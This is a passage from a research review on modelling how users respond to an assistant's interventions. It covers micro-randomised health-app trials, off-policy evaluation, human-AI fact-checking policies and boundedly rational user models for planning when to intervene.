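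They also claim that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, but acknowledge that their argument is mostly qualitative. They argue that biases are intricate, that people and cultures disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive goals from behaviour. These points show that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is considerably longer than the absurd ones. Human behaviour is complex too, and if goals and biased planning really produce it, the sensible explanation could be its shortest description. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to include the behaviour. This objection has some force, but it doesn't affect the mirror image, so simplicity still can't single out the sensible explanation without at least one further assumption.

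Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried adding such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know the person's goals in some tasks. Either addition excludes the mirror image. In tests on simulated people, learning the biases could give better estimates of goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that learned them planned less accurately than an exact method, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with known human biases.

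*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines the planners that researchers most often assume and finds that several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, even when the assumed planner is correct. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which action is best.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and designers could build these into an assistant. Asking users what they want assumes, for example, that people mostly know and say what they want. Researchers make similar assumptions when they judge how people use an assistant. Mayer and Steyvers concluded that their participants took too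 much advice on easy trials, since taking it lowered the number of correct decisions they made per minute. But a participant who was happy to work more slowly in exchange for a second opinion would have behaved the same way without making a mistake.

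## Which data can tell rival response models apart?

To choose between two response models that fit the same record, researchers need data from situations where the models' predictions differ. These are often moments when the assistant would normally have spoken but stayed silent, or the reverse. The most direct way to get such data is to randomize when the assistant speaks.

### Randomising each intervention

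In a *micro-randomised trial*, an app chooses at random whether to intervene, many times for each user. Klasnja and colleagues proposed the design in 2015 because theories of behaviour were too coarse to specify when an app should offer help. Because the choice is random, neither the user's mood nor the difficulty of the task can confound the comparison between moments with and without an intervention.

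The assistant in the earlier example advised at every step, and adherence fell by 30% each time. Either the advice wore users out or their interest faded with time. Suppose the assistant instead tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to advise. After five steps, some users will have had advice once and others four times. If advice wears users out, adherence will be 0.70 among those advised once and 0.24 among those advised four times. If interest fades with time, it will be 0.17 in both groups. A few hundred users would be enough to show which model is right.

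HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, was an early test of the design. Up to five times a day for six weeks, the app either sent a suggestion, with probability 0.6, or did nothing. Each of the 44 users had chosen the times. Some suggestions were to go for a walk, and others were to break up a spell of sitting. The researchers counted steps over the next 30 minutes. Without a suggestion, users took an average of 253 steps.

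| Suggestion | Extra steps, average over the study | Extra steps at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
| Walking | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |

The average effect of 14% was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions had a significant effect, but suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. The effects were large at first and faded over the weeks.

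The fading could again be due to the suggestions or the passage of time, and this trial could not easily separate the two. Users were available at about 80% of the 210 moments, so a typical user would have received about 101 suggestions, and chance alone would put nearly everyone between 88 and 113. Each user's running total therefore rose almost in step with time. The number on a single day varies more by chance. A user who is available at four moments in a day gets no suggestions on 3% of such days and four on 13%. The design can therefore show whether yesterday's suggestions weaken the effect of today's, but it is poor at showing whether a month of suggestions does. To test that, researchers would have to assign some users a low rate of suggestions and others a high one.

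The rate at which a trial sends messages also affects the size of the effect it measures. These trials measure a *causal excursion effect*, which *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines as the effect of departing briefly from the trial's random schedule. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) gives a formula for the case where consecutive messages tire the user. Suppose each message adds 100 steps to a user's final total, but every pair of consecutive messages takes away 50. If the trial sends messages at 10% of moments, one more message adds 100 − 2 × 0.1 × 50 = 90 steps on average. At 60% it adds 40, and if the app already sends messages at all the other moments, it adds nothing. A planner that used the estimate of 90 for an assistant that sends messages much more often would badly overestimate the benefit.

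### Newer trials

*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger recent trial. Four times a day for six months, an app for people with high blood pressure sent a notification about exercise or diet with probability 0.25. The analysis covers 287 people and 187,517 of these random choices.

Exercise notifications changed step counts in the next hour by 1% (95% confidence interval −2% to +4%), and diet notifications did not increase the low-salt food choices recorded over the next day. But diet notifications nearly doubled app use in the next hour, an effect that shrank over the six months but never disappeared. The researchers chose app use as an outcome after the trial, so this is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but the effect is large and its confidence interval is narrow.

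Researchers would conclude that the notifications worked if their response model measured success by app openings, but that they did nothing if it used steps. The complete programme, however, increased daily activity by 489 steps and reduced salt intake compared with a control group. Golbus and colleagues suggest that using the app may have produced these changes, or that the notifications may have worked too slowly for the trial's short-term measures to detect. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by randomising each notification if they look only at the next hour or day.

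In a smaller trial, *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students practised therapy conversations over five weeks. After each practice, the tool randomly gave them AI feedback or none, and asked them to reflect either on the whole session or on individual remarks they had made. Compared with session reflection without feedback, AI feedback alone changed the students' ratings of what they had learned by 0.05 points on a 7-point scale, and reflection on individual remarks alone changed them by −0.55, but neither difference was significant. The two together raised the ratings by 1.29 points (0.29 to 2.29). A response model that added up the separate effects of feedback and reflection would not have predicted this increase. But the ratings cover only 91 of 171 practices, and students who found a session useless may have been less willing to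 rate it.

Researchers can also randomise between whole systems. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes a 30-day study that randomly assigns each person to one of five systems each day, some of which use a language model to write the message. This makes good use of a small sample when each message has only a brief effect. But if one system's messages annoy people, researchers may wrongly attribute the effect to the next day's system. All five systems send one message a day, at a time the person prefers, so the study can compare message content but not when it would be better to send no message.

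### What these trials miss

To look for lasting effects, Qian reanalysed data from 37 HeartSteps users, using their average daily steps in the sixth week as the outcome. Averaged over the first five weeks, the estimated effect of one suggestion was an extra 69 steps a day, with a confidence interval from −107 to 245. The estimate for the first suggestion was 344 steps a day (−74 to 761), and it fell by 3.4 with each later moment. Qian concludes that early suggestions may matter most for forming a habit. That is plausible, but both intervals include zero. An effect of 344 steps a day is also probably too large for a single message five weeks later, since it would be about twice the immediate effect of an early suggestion.

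Such an analysis still changes only one message at a time within the trial's schedule. A planner needs to compare complete policies, and the trial has little data on many of them. A week of HeartSteps has about 28 available moments, each with a 0.4 probability of no suggestion, so the probability that a user receives none all week is 0.4 to the power 28, or about 7 in a trillion. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence of what a week without suggestions would do. Qian warns that estimates for policies far from the trial's own can become unstable.

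Dropout reduces the evidence further. A quarter of the participants in the trial by Golbus and colleagues stayed enrolled for 37 days or less, out of a possible 180, so estimates for the later months mostly describe those who remained. The problem was worse in a 28-day trial of a gambling app. *Acceptability of the content and functionality of a just-in-time adaptive intervention* (Rodda, Merkouris and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the app, which asked users three times a day how they were doing and randomised them only if their answers suggested that they needed help. Users answered 30% of these check-ins, and the share who used the app each week fell from 98% to 48%. The trial found no significant short-term effect of the help, and it could not measure the effect of help on people who had stopped answering. Users also received a small payment for each answer, so an app that doesn't pay them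 might lose people faster.

Analysts sometimes add to this problem by leaving out people with patchy data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* selected ten participants from a year-long successor to the HeartSteps trial, all with less than 40% of their key data missing and enough variation in their measurements. This selection makes the model easier to fit, but bases it on people who stayed engaged.

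Data on badly timed help are missing for a better reason. Qian notes that researchers may rule out moments when a message would be unsafe or unethical, and HeartSteps never sent suggestions to people who were driving. Its users also chose the times of day themselves. The trial therefore compared silence with fairly well-timed messages, and a planner cannot use it to estimate the harm from badly timed ones. Laboratory studies can fill part of this gap. Mayer and Steyvers, for example, used pop-ups that blocked the answer buttons. But researchers should not randomise warnings to drivers at dangerous moments, so for some interventions the response model will have to rely on simulators or cautious assumptions.

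### Evaluating a new policy from old records

Trials are slow, so researchers also use records of an old policy to try to estimate what a new one would have achieved. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. The simplest method gives more weight to records in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. If the old assistant made one decision a day by tossing a coin, about one week in 128 will match a given week-long plan, and the average outcome of those weeks estimates the plan's value. The method works even if the user's state is hidden, as long as the old assistant based its decisions only on recorded information and chance.

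If the log leaves out a confounder, the estimate can be biased, but two separate clues to the confounder can sometimes correct the error. In the earlier example, half of all tasks were hard and the assistant mostly helped with those, so help appeared to lower the success rate by 38 percentage points when it actually raised it by 10. Suppose the log omits difficulty but shows whether the user reread the instructions before starting, and whether another user had got stuck on the same task. Each is true of 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones. The two clues are related to each other, and to success, only through difficulty.

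| Tasks | Other user got stuck | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| With help, instructions reread | 78% | 32% |
| With help, not reread | 62% | 48% |
| Without help, instructions reread | 38% | 62% |
| Without help, not reread | 22% | 78% |

Among tasks with help, the success rate falls by one percentage point for each point that the share in the middle column rises. Across all tasks, that share is 50%. Extending this linear relationship to 50% gives a success rate of 60% with help, and the same calculation for tasks without help gives 50%. The difference of 10 points is the true effect of help, which the researcher can calculate without ever seeing which tasks were hard.

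The calculation depends on how informative the clues are. If users reread the instructions on 55% of hard tasks and 45% of easy ones, the two points for tasks with help would lie only 2 percentage points apart in the middle column instead of 17. The same sampling error would tilt the line about eight times as much. If rereading had nothing to do with difficulty, the points would coincide and would not determine a line.

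*Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2019) uses earlier and later observations of the same user as the two clues, and repeats the correction at every step. The method needs at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and after every action the present observation must still carry enough information about the previous one. If the hidden state is drawn independently at each step, past observations give no information about it and the method fails. An assistant that only sees replies to its prompts learns nothing on steps when it sends no prompt, so it would need another signal, such as typing. The researchers warn that even when the conditions hold, the calculation may need very large samples.

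*Proximal* methods replace the straight line with a more general *bridge function*, which converts the observed clues into a prediction that is right on average for each hidden state. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines this function with a second one that replaces the weights on matching records. Researchers have to assume that these functions exist, and they often also assume *completeness*, which *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) states formally. Roughly, completeness means that every difference between hidden states must show up in the clues. For a finite number of states, *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) gives a condition that requires at least as many distinguishable patterns of clues as hidden states. A single yes-or-no clue is therefore not enough for a user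 who may be attentive, busy or annoyed.

The log cannot confirm this, because it does not show how many states the user has. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves the estimation by using separate data to fit nuisance quantities and to evaluate them, but it still assumes that bridge functions exist and that completeness holds. If the designer controls the assistant, it is easier to log everything the assistant uses to make its choices and to keep a little randomness in them.

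### Predicting the response without a full psychological model

A designer can sometimes choose a policy without deciding between the rival explanations. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) shows this for fact-checking. An AI system estimates the probability that a statement is true. The designer chooses whether to let the system classify the statement alone or to pass it to a person, and how much of the estimate to reveal.

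Their method needs one curve, V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly after the AI gives a probability of x. Economists call this a *sufficient statistic* because it contains everything the designer needs to know about people's behaviour. This assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people see. People who see 0.7 must do equally well whether the AI's own estimate was 0.7 or the system averaged cases at 0.5 and 0.9. If that holds, the designer can use the curve to predict accuracy under any policy that reports or averages the AI's estimates in this way, including untried ones.

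To estimate the curve, Agarwal and colleagues showed estimates from the language model GPT-4o to 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements. When the estimate was completely uncertain (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had copied it. The best policy is therefore to automate those high-confidence cases and give people the rest. The curve also bends upwards, meaning precise estimates help more than vague ones, so people should see the AI's estimate for every case they receive.

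The researchers then tested five policies on new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show estimates for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, show no individual estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything, with estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, with three levels of estimate | 73.2% | 72.5% |
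| People decide everything, without estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points, and the method correctly identified the best policies. But it overestimated the gain from showing estimates when people decide everything, which matters to an assistant deciding whether to speak. It predicted a gain of 6.2 points, and the actual gain was 3.5. Using a curve from the second group of participants lowers the prediction only to 5.5. Agarwal and colleagues think that statements the AI is confident about are also easier for people, which breaks the assumption slightly. A designer who required a gain of at least 5 points to justify an interruption would have wrongly chosen to show the estimates.

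The curve does not show why people give the AI too little weight, because distrust of the AI and overconfidence in their own judgement could each produce the same V. The best policy for automating and revealing estimates is the same in both cases, but a designer who wants to train users needs to know the reason. Identifying it took more data and more assumptions. By comparing judgements made with and without AI estimates, the researchers calculated that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting distrust by 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so the explanation may not transfer to other users.

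The method can also predict the effect of a better AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, the best policy would pass 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation. This assumes that people would do as well on statements where the newer model is uncertain as on those where GPT-4o was. People may do worse, since these statements are probably harder.

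Each statement here is a separate decision, whereas reminders sent over several weeks are linked, because the user's reaction to each one depends on the earlier ones. The approach would work for deciding when to send reminders only if researchers could find a short summary of the user's history, such as the number of recent interventions, that captures everything relevant to the next response.

### Predicting what a user will do next

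Language models can predict people's actions from much richer records. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks with an AI agent that operates a web browser. The participants could take over at any point, and they took 1,476 of the roughly 4,200 recorded actions. They stepped in to correct mistakes, to enforce preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to handle pages the agent couldn't. The researchers trained models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would intervene.

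The trained models were 61% to 63% better at this than the same models without the training. In a live test, users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. The live result matters more because it comes from changing what the agent does.

Prediction scores are harder to interpret. People intervened at about one step in eight in the training and test data, so a model that always predicts "no intervention" would be right 87.5% of the time. Guo and colleagues therefore also use a timing score that penalises early false alarms. By their formula, a model that never predicts an intervention scores 0.68, while one that raises a single false alarm three steps before the intervention and then predicts the right moment scores 0.42. Whether this ranking is right depends on how much an unnecessary question bothers the user compared with a missed mistake.

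The researchers also divided the data by task session instead of by person, so the same people could appear in both training and testing. The models may do less well with people who weren't in the training data. The models also learn when people stepped in, which may not be when they should have. If a user overlooked a wrong date on a booking form, the data label that step as one where the agent was right to continue.

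Users may also react to the new policy, like those who took an assistant's silence as approval. Once the agent asks at the right moments, users may stop watching for mistakes, and a model that predicted every recorded intervention could still miss this change. In their review, Moghaddam and Alipour find a similar gap in benchmarks, which score how accurately people's states are estimated but not whether those estimates lead to better interventions.

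### Language models as stand-ins for users

If a language model could act as the user, a designer could test many timing policies quickly. *Centaur*, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, is the best-known attempt at a general model of human choice. They trained an existing language model on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment.

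This is better training data for the purpose than one assistant's log, because experimenters deliberately vary the situations people face. But few psychology experiments resemble living with an assistant for months, and participants in a paid session have little reason to leave, so predicting their next choice does not show when a real user would switch an assistant off.

Training a language model on an assistant's own log would not necessarily help. If that assistant never stayed silent, the model could predict every reply perfectly, but its simulation of a week of silence would still depend on what it had learned from other data. That simulation could look realistic even if it was wrong.

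Researchers should therefore run simulated users through both arms of a randomised trial and check whether the difference between the arms matches the human result, rather than test how well they predict the next reply. Even fairly accurate averages can give the wrong difference. In the fact-checking experiment, errors of less than two points in each policy's average nearly doubled one predicted effect. To match the blood pressure trial, simulated users would have to open the app more often after a notification about diet but walk no further after one about exercise.

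Published trials are an imperfect test of a language model's predictions, because its training data may include the results. Unfinished trials avoid this problem. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* (Fuchs, Brügger and colleagues, October 2026) sets out the plan for a micro-randomised trial of reminders to record meals. Anyone who thinks a language model can stand in for users could publish its predictions before the results come out.

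## How accurate must a response model be?

Every response model mispredicts people to some degree. Those errors matter to the user when they make the assistant intervene at the wrong times, and a model's average accuracy is a poor measure of whether they do.

### Errors that change decisions

In the office example, the assistant should prompt when the chance that the user is attentive exceeds 0.43. Suppose the user is writing 95% of the time, and the true chance is 0.10 while the user is writing and 0.70 during short breaks.

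| | While writing | During breaks | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 0.10 | 0.70 | |
| Model A | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.015 |

An assistant using Model A always makes the right choice, even though the model is badly wrong about everything. Model B is almost perfect on average, but an assistant using it never prompts, so it misses an expected gain of 0.19 at every break.

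A small error can't do much harm in a single decision of this kind. An error of 0.05 changes the decision only when the true chance is within 0.05 of the threshold, where prompting and silence are almost equally good, so it loses at most 0.035.

Moderate errors in estimating the user's reaction also do little harm in the switch-off model from earlier. With users who never return, an assistant that underestimated the risk of a switch-off by half would lose only 1.4% of what the best policy achieves, and one that overestimated it by a factor of two would lose 1.8%. An assistant that ignored the risk would lose 12%. In this model, including the user's reaction matters much more than estimating its size precisely.

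Small errors are more serious when one missed intervention can end the user's progress.

### A user who plans with distorted values

In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) study goals that require long effort with little immediate reward, such as physiotherapy for an injured shoulder. In their model, the user is also a planner. Shin, Swaroop and colleagues (2022) had proposed this idea for health apps in *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

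The user moves along a chain of states towards the goal. At each step they either do the exercises, which are a burden but may bring them one state closer, or skip them and risk losing progress or quitting for good. They choose the plan that looks best to them, but if they discount the future too heavily or find the exercises too unpleasant, that plan never reaches the goal.

The assistant can intervene in two ways: by making the user more far-sighted, for example by having them imagine a future event as if it were happening now, or by lightening the burden, for example with a badge. Each intervention carries a penalty, and its effect lasts for one step.

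If every session brings the user one state closer, the value they see in carrying on with n sessions left is

$$V(n)=\delta^{n}G-C\,\frac{1-\delta^{n}}{1-\delta}$$

where G is the value of the goal, C is the burden of a session and δ is the user's own discount factor. In an invented example, G is 10, C is 1, δ is 0.5 and quitting is worth 0. Imagining the future raises δ to 0.8 for that step, and a badge lowers C to 0.6.

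| Sessions left | No intervention | Imagining the future | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.08 | −0.85 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 1.14 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 2.68 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.40 |

The user carries on when the value is positive. With five sessions left, neither intervention persuades them to carry on. With three or four left, imagining the future does, and with one or two left, they carry on without help.

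Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy for any user of this kind has three windows: one where help cannot work, one where it works, and one where it is not needed. In the first and last windows, an intervention would not change what the user does, so the assistant would incur the penalty with no benefit. Any of the windows can be empty.

A high penalty for intervening shrinks the middle window. Suppose the assistant receives a reward of 3 if the user reaches the goal and a penalty of 2 for each intervention. With three sessions left, one intervention is enough, because the user finishes the last two sessions alone. With four left, the assistant would need two interventions. Their total penalty of 4 exceeds the reward, so it should not start.

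Under this policy, the assistant sends nothing to the people furthest from their goal. Silence is the best of its options for them, but a call from a physiotherapist might work better.

### Why different users call for the same policy

The best policy depends only on where the windows begin and end, so very different users can share it. For example, a second patient discounts the future less than the first (δ = 0.6) but finds each session more unpleasant (C = 1.6). Alone, both patients carry on only when one or two sessions are left. For both, imagining the future works with three or four left and fails with five.

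Using one patient's model for the other would give the wrong discount factor and burden. It would also give the wrong prediction about the badge, which works with three sessions left for the first patient but not for the second. But when three or four sessions are left, an assistant that suggested imagining the future would still be doing the best it could for both patients.

Nofshin and colleagues therefore call two models of a user equivalent if they lead to the same best policy, even if they predict different behaviour. They prove that some version of the chain produces every possible three-window policy. The chain can therefore stand in for several more complicated users:

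- people whose motivation grows as they approach the goal
- people whose progress has several measures that reduce to one distance
- people who might quit suddenly for any of several reasons
- people on whom the interventions backfire, for whom the middle window is empty

It cannot stand in for a patient who needs help in the first week and again in the last, but not in between.

The theorem says that a suitable chain exists, but not that an assistant will find it. Fitting selects the parameters that best predict the user's behaviour, and when the model has the wrong form, other parameters may give a better policy. (Some researchers therefore train models directly for the quality of their decisions.)

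Errors near the edge of a window are also harmful. Suppose a third patient has a discount factor of 0.5 and a true burden of 0.75, but the assistant estimates the burden as 0.70. With three sessions left, the assistant calculates that carrying on is worth 0.03 to the patient, so it stays silent. The true value is −0.06, so the patient skips the session. Until it corrected its estimate, the assistant would repeatedly help this patient get from four sessions left to three, then let them slip back.

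### Simulations with the wrong model

Nofshin and colleagues tested the chain model on 200 simulated users, each of whom made 15 attempts to reach the goal. The assistant estimated each user's parameters from their behaviour. When users followed the chain model, an assistant using it matched an all-knowing one after fewer attempts than any alternative. A standard method that learns only from rewards needed at least 100 attempts to do better than choosing at random.

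The researchers then broke the model's assumptions one at a time and compared the results on the sixth attempt with the best of five alternatives. They report that the chain model did best in 9 of 12 tests when the errors were mild, although the figures in their table show it ahead in 10. When the errors were severe it led in 7, sometimes by less than the margin of error. These are some of the average rewards, where higher (less negative) is better:

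| What the model got wrong | Chain, mild error | Best alternative | Chain, severe error | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| User sometimes picks the worse action | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Distance from quitting mismeasured | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Progress to the goal mismeasured | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

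A user who quits scores −50, so the 9-point gap in the first row is roughly equivalent to one more user in five quitting.

The chain model did worst when it mismeasured progress. This makes sense because an assistant that overestimates how close a patient is to the goal misplaces every window.

When the burden varied, even the all-knowing assistant struggled, and Nofshin and colleagues conclude that burden is especially important to model well. The test may exaggerate its importance, because in the mild tests the burden and the value of the goal each varied by up to 0.5 in either direction. The average burden was between 0.2 and 1, while the goal was worth between 5 and 15, so the same variation could remove the burden entirely but hardly changed the value of the goal.

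The simulations also favoured the assistant in other ways. The results cover only users whom an all-knowing assistant could have led to the goal. Users who quit also came back for the next attempt, so by the sixth attempt the assistant had learned from five earlier ones, whereas a real patient who abandons an app may never return.

The model also assumes that interventions have no lasting effect, which leaves out habituation. The assistant can repeat the same exercise throughout the middle window without it becoming less effective. If repetition did make the exercise less effective, the position of the window would depend on the assistant's recent actions as well as the user's progress.

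*Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Nofshin, 2025) summarises the work that followed. Observing a user in a single setting is not enough to tell whether they are short-sighted or see little value in the goal. Observing them in several settings can help, but it is hard to choose which settings to show them. In October 2025, a study with language learners was still under way to test whether the approach improves real people's behaviour.

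### When the assistant must also infer the goal

The assistant in these simulations knew the user's goal. If it has to infer that goal from the user's behaviour, errors in its response model also distort its estimate of the goal.

Suppose a user accepts 48% of reminders to take a break, and the assistant assumes that someone indifferent to breaks would accept half. It infers that the user would slightly rather keep working. But if the user never saw 10% of the reminders, they accepted 53% of those they saw, which suggests that they slightly prefer the breaks.

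The inferred preference changes only a little here. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the error can be much larger when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

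The proof constructs this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. These changes are too narrow to affect the person's overall behaviour much, but the assistant's data consist entirely of those actions.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely and put more weight on a second, reassuring result. It requires *log-concavity*, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the model and the person. The paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

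Their experiments, in grid mazes and a game about landing a spacecraft, support the second result. One used data from 10 human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the assumed model came closer to the players' behaviour, the error in the inferred reward shrank. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in a growing share of a policy trained to imitate the same players, so it was bound to approach their behaviour. A designer who corrects one error in a model of a real person may leave a more important one uncorrected.

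*Human irrationality*, an earlier paper by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), studied which errors matter most. In simulations, the assistant's inferences were much less accurate when it assumed that people choose noisily but sensibly and they actually had some other bias, such as short-sightedness. Results were often much better when the assistant assumed the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. The switch-off example showed the same pattern.

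Neither study removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would determine the reward uniquely if the human model were correct. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* examines how far this fails for people who do not discount in the usual exponential way.

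### Testing a policy on several user models

Designers often test a new policy on simulated users who follow the same model the assistant planned with. Education researchers have long used simulated students to compare teaching policies. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) warn in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* that existing simulation methods can overestimate how well a new policy will work. They propose also testing each policy on student models other than the one that produced it. In two case studies, on a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task, they show how this could reveal which policies may fail with real students and which may help them.

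The same method applies to the earlier example in which adherence falls either because advice wears users out or because their interest fades with time. This table adds a third plan to the two compared there:

| Plan for six tasks | Expected gain if advice wears users out | Expected gain if interest fades |
|---|---|---|
| Advise on all six | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Advise on the first and last | 0.75 | 0.22 |
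| Advise only on the last | 1.00 | 0.17 |

A designer who tested the last plan only on the model used to produce it would expect a gain of 1.00, but the second column shows that the gain could be as low as 0.17. No plan is best under both models, so the designer still has to judge how likely each model is. Advising only on the last task has the highest expected gain if the chance that advice wears users out is above about one in six.

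This safeguard requires building and fitting several models, and it can reveal only problems that at least one of them can represent. If every simulated user stays to the end, no test will show that a policy drives people away. The quality of simulated users is also uncertain. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that many researchers train and evaluate tutoring systems on students simulated by language models, but that few have measured how realistic those students are. They propose measures of the students' language, behaviour and thinking.

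### Planning for the worst plausible model

A planner can instead choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the plausible models. In the table, that policy is to advise on all six tasks, which guarantees 0.31. Compared with advising only on the last task, it gains 0.14 if interest fades but loses 0.69 if advice wears users out. Worst-case planning ignores how likely each model is, so one far-fetched model can determine the whole policy.

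In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) apply a milder form of this caution to a single parameter. Their user can pursue a valuable goal, such as exercising, or settle for a closer distraction, such as watching television. Psychologists find that people usually discount *hyperbolically*, so a reward t steps away keeps a fraction 1/(1 + kt) of its value, where a larger k means a more short-sighted person. Planning is much easier with exponential discounting, where the fraction is δ^t.

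The researchers look for a δ low enough that the assistant never overestimates the user's patience. The highest safe value depends on how far away the goal and the distraction are, so they take the lowest of these values over all distances, which is 1/(1 + k).

Suppose k is 1, so δ is 0.5, and a goal worth 1 is two steps away. The user values it at 1/3, but the assistant assumes they value it at 0.25. The assistant therefore intervenes when an immediate distraction is worth more than 0.25, although the user needs help only when it is worth more than 1/3. Between those values, the user would have chosen the goal anyway. An older approximation sets δ to e^(−k), which lowers the assumed value of the goal to 0.14 and leads to even more unnecessary help.

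The proof that the assistant never misses a needed intervention assumes that the user's actions have predictable results, that effort is no burden, and that the assistant knows k, which researchers can estimate with a questionnaire. The proof also requires the assistant to plan as if its interventions were as effective as possible.

In simulations, Moore and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions and made the assistant learn how the environment worked. All the simulated users discounted hyperbolically. An assistant that modelled this correctly predicted the users' values better than one that used the cautious exponential model, but it missed more needed interventions and earned less reward. When the researchers gave it a correct model of the environment, it did as well as an all-knowing assistant. The more accurate user model had done worse only because it was more sensitive to errors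 in what the assistant had learned about the environment.

The comparison favoured the cautious assistant in some respects. The cautious assistant assumed that interventions had the greatest possible effect, while the other assistant used the true effect, so some of the cautious assistant's advantage may come from this assumption instead of its discount factor. Every episode also began at a point where the best policy was to intervene. The assistant scored 1 if the user reached the goal, −1 if they chose the distraction and −0.1 for each intervention, so one missed opportunity could lower the score by as much as 20 unnecessary interventions would.

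Moore and colleagues chose these scores because they think missing a needed intervention does more harm than making an unnecessary one, which only annoys the user. But in the experiments by Mayer and Steyvers, frequent pop-ups made people more likely to switch the assistant off. A designer worried about people switching it off should plan for the most easily annoyed plausible user rather than the most short-sighted one, and the cautious policy would then be to intervene less.

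## Do planned interventions help real people over time?

Researchers used simulations or single sessions to test most of the planned policies described so far. SAHELI, a system that chose which mothers in India a health worker should phone each week, had much longer and larger trials. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project ran from 2020 to 2025 and served more than 350,000 women.

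The charity ARMMAN runs the Indian programme mentioned earlier, which makes recorded health calls to pregnant women and new mothers. The messages last a minute or two, and about 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but they have time for only a few hundred calls a week. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes how researchers first used the records of over 300,000 women to predict who would stop listening. Such predictions can flag more women than the staff can call, so the researchers turned to restless bandits and the Whittle index, which ranks people by the future benefit of calling them.

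### A two-state model of each mother

In SAHELI's model, a woman is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The phone records show this directly, so the planner needs no belief about a hidden state, and the model is a simpler relative of a POMDP. (It can't distinguish a woman who is interested from one who leaves the phone playing.)

Four probabilities describe each woman: her chance of being engaged next week if she is engaged now, with and without a call, and the same two chances if she is not. Take two invented women who have both stopped listening:

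| | Stays engaged, once engaged | Returns without a call | Returns after a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

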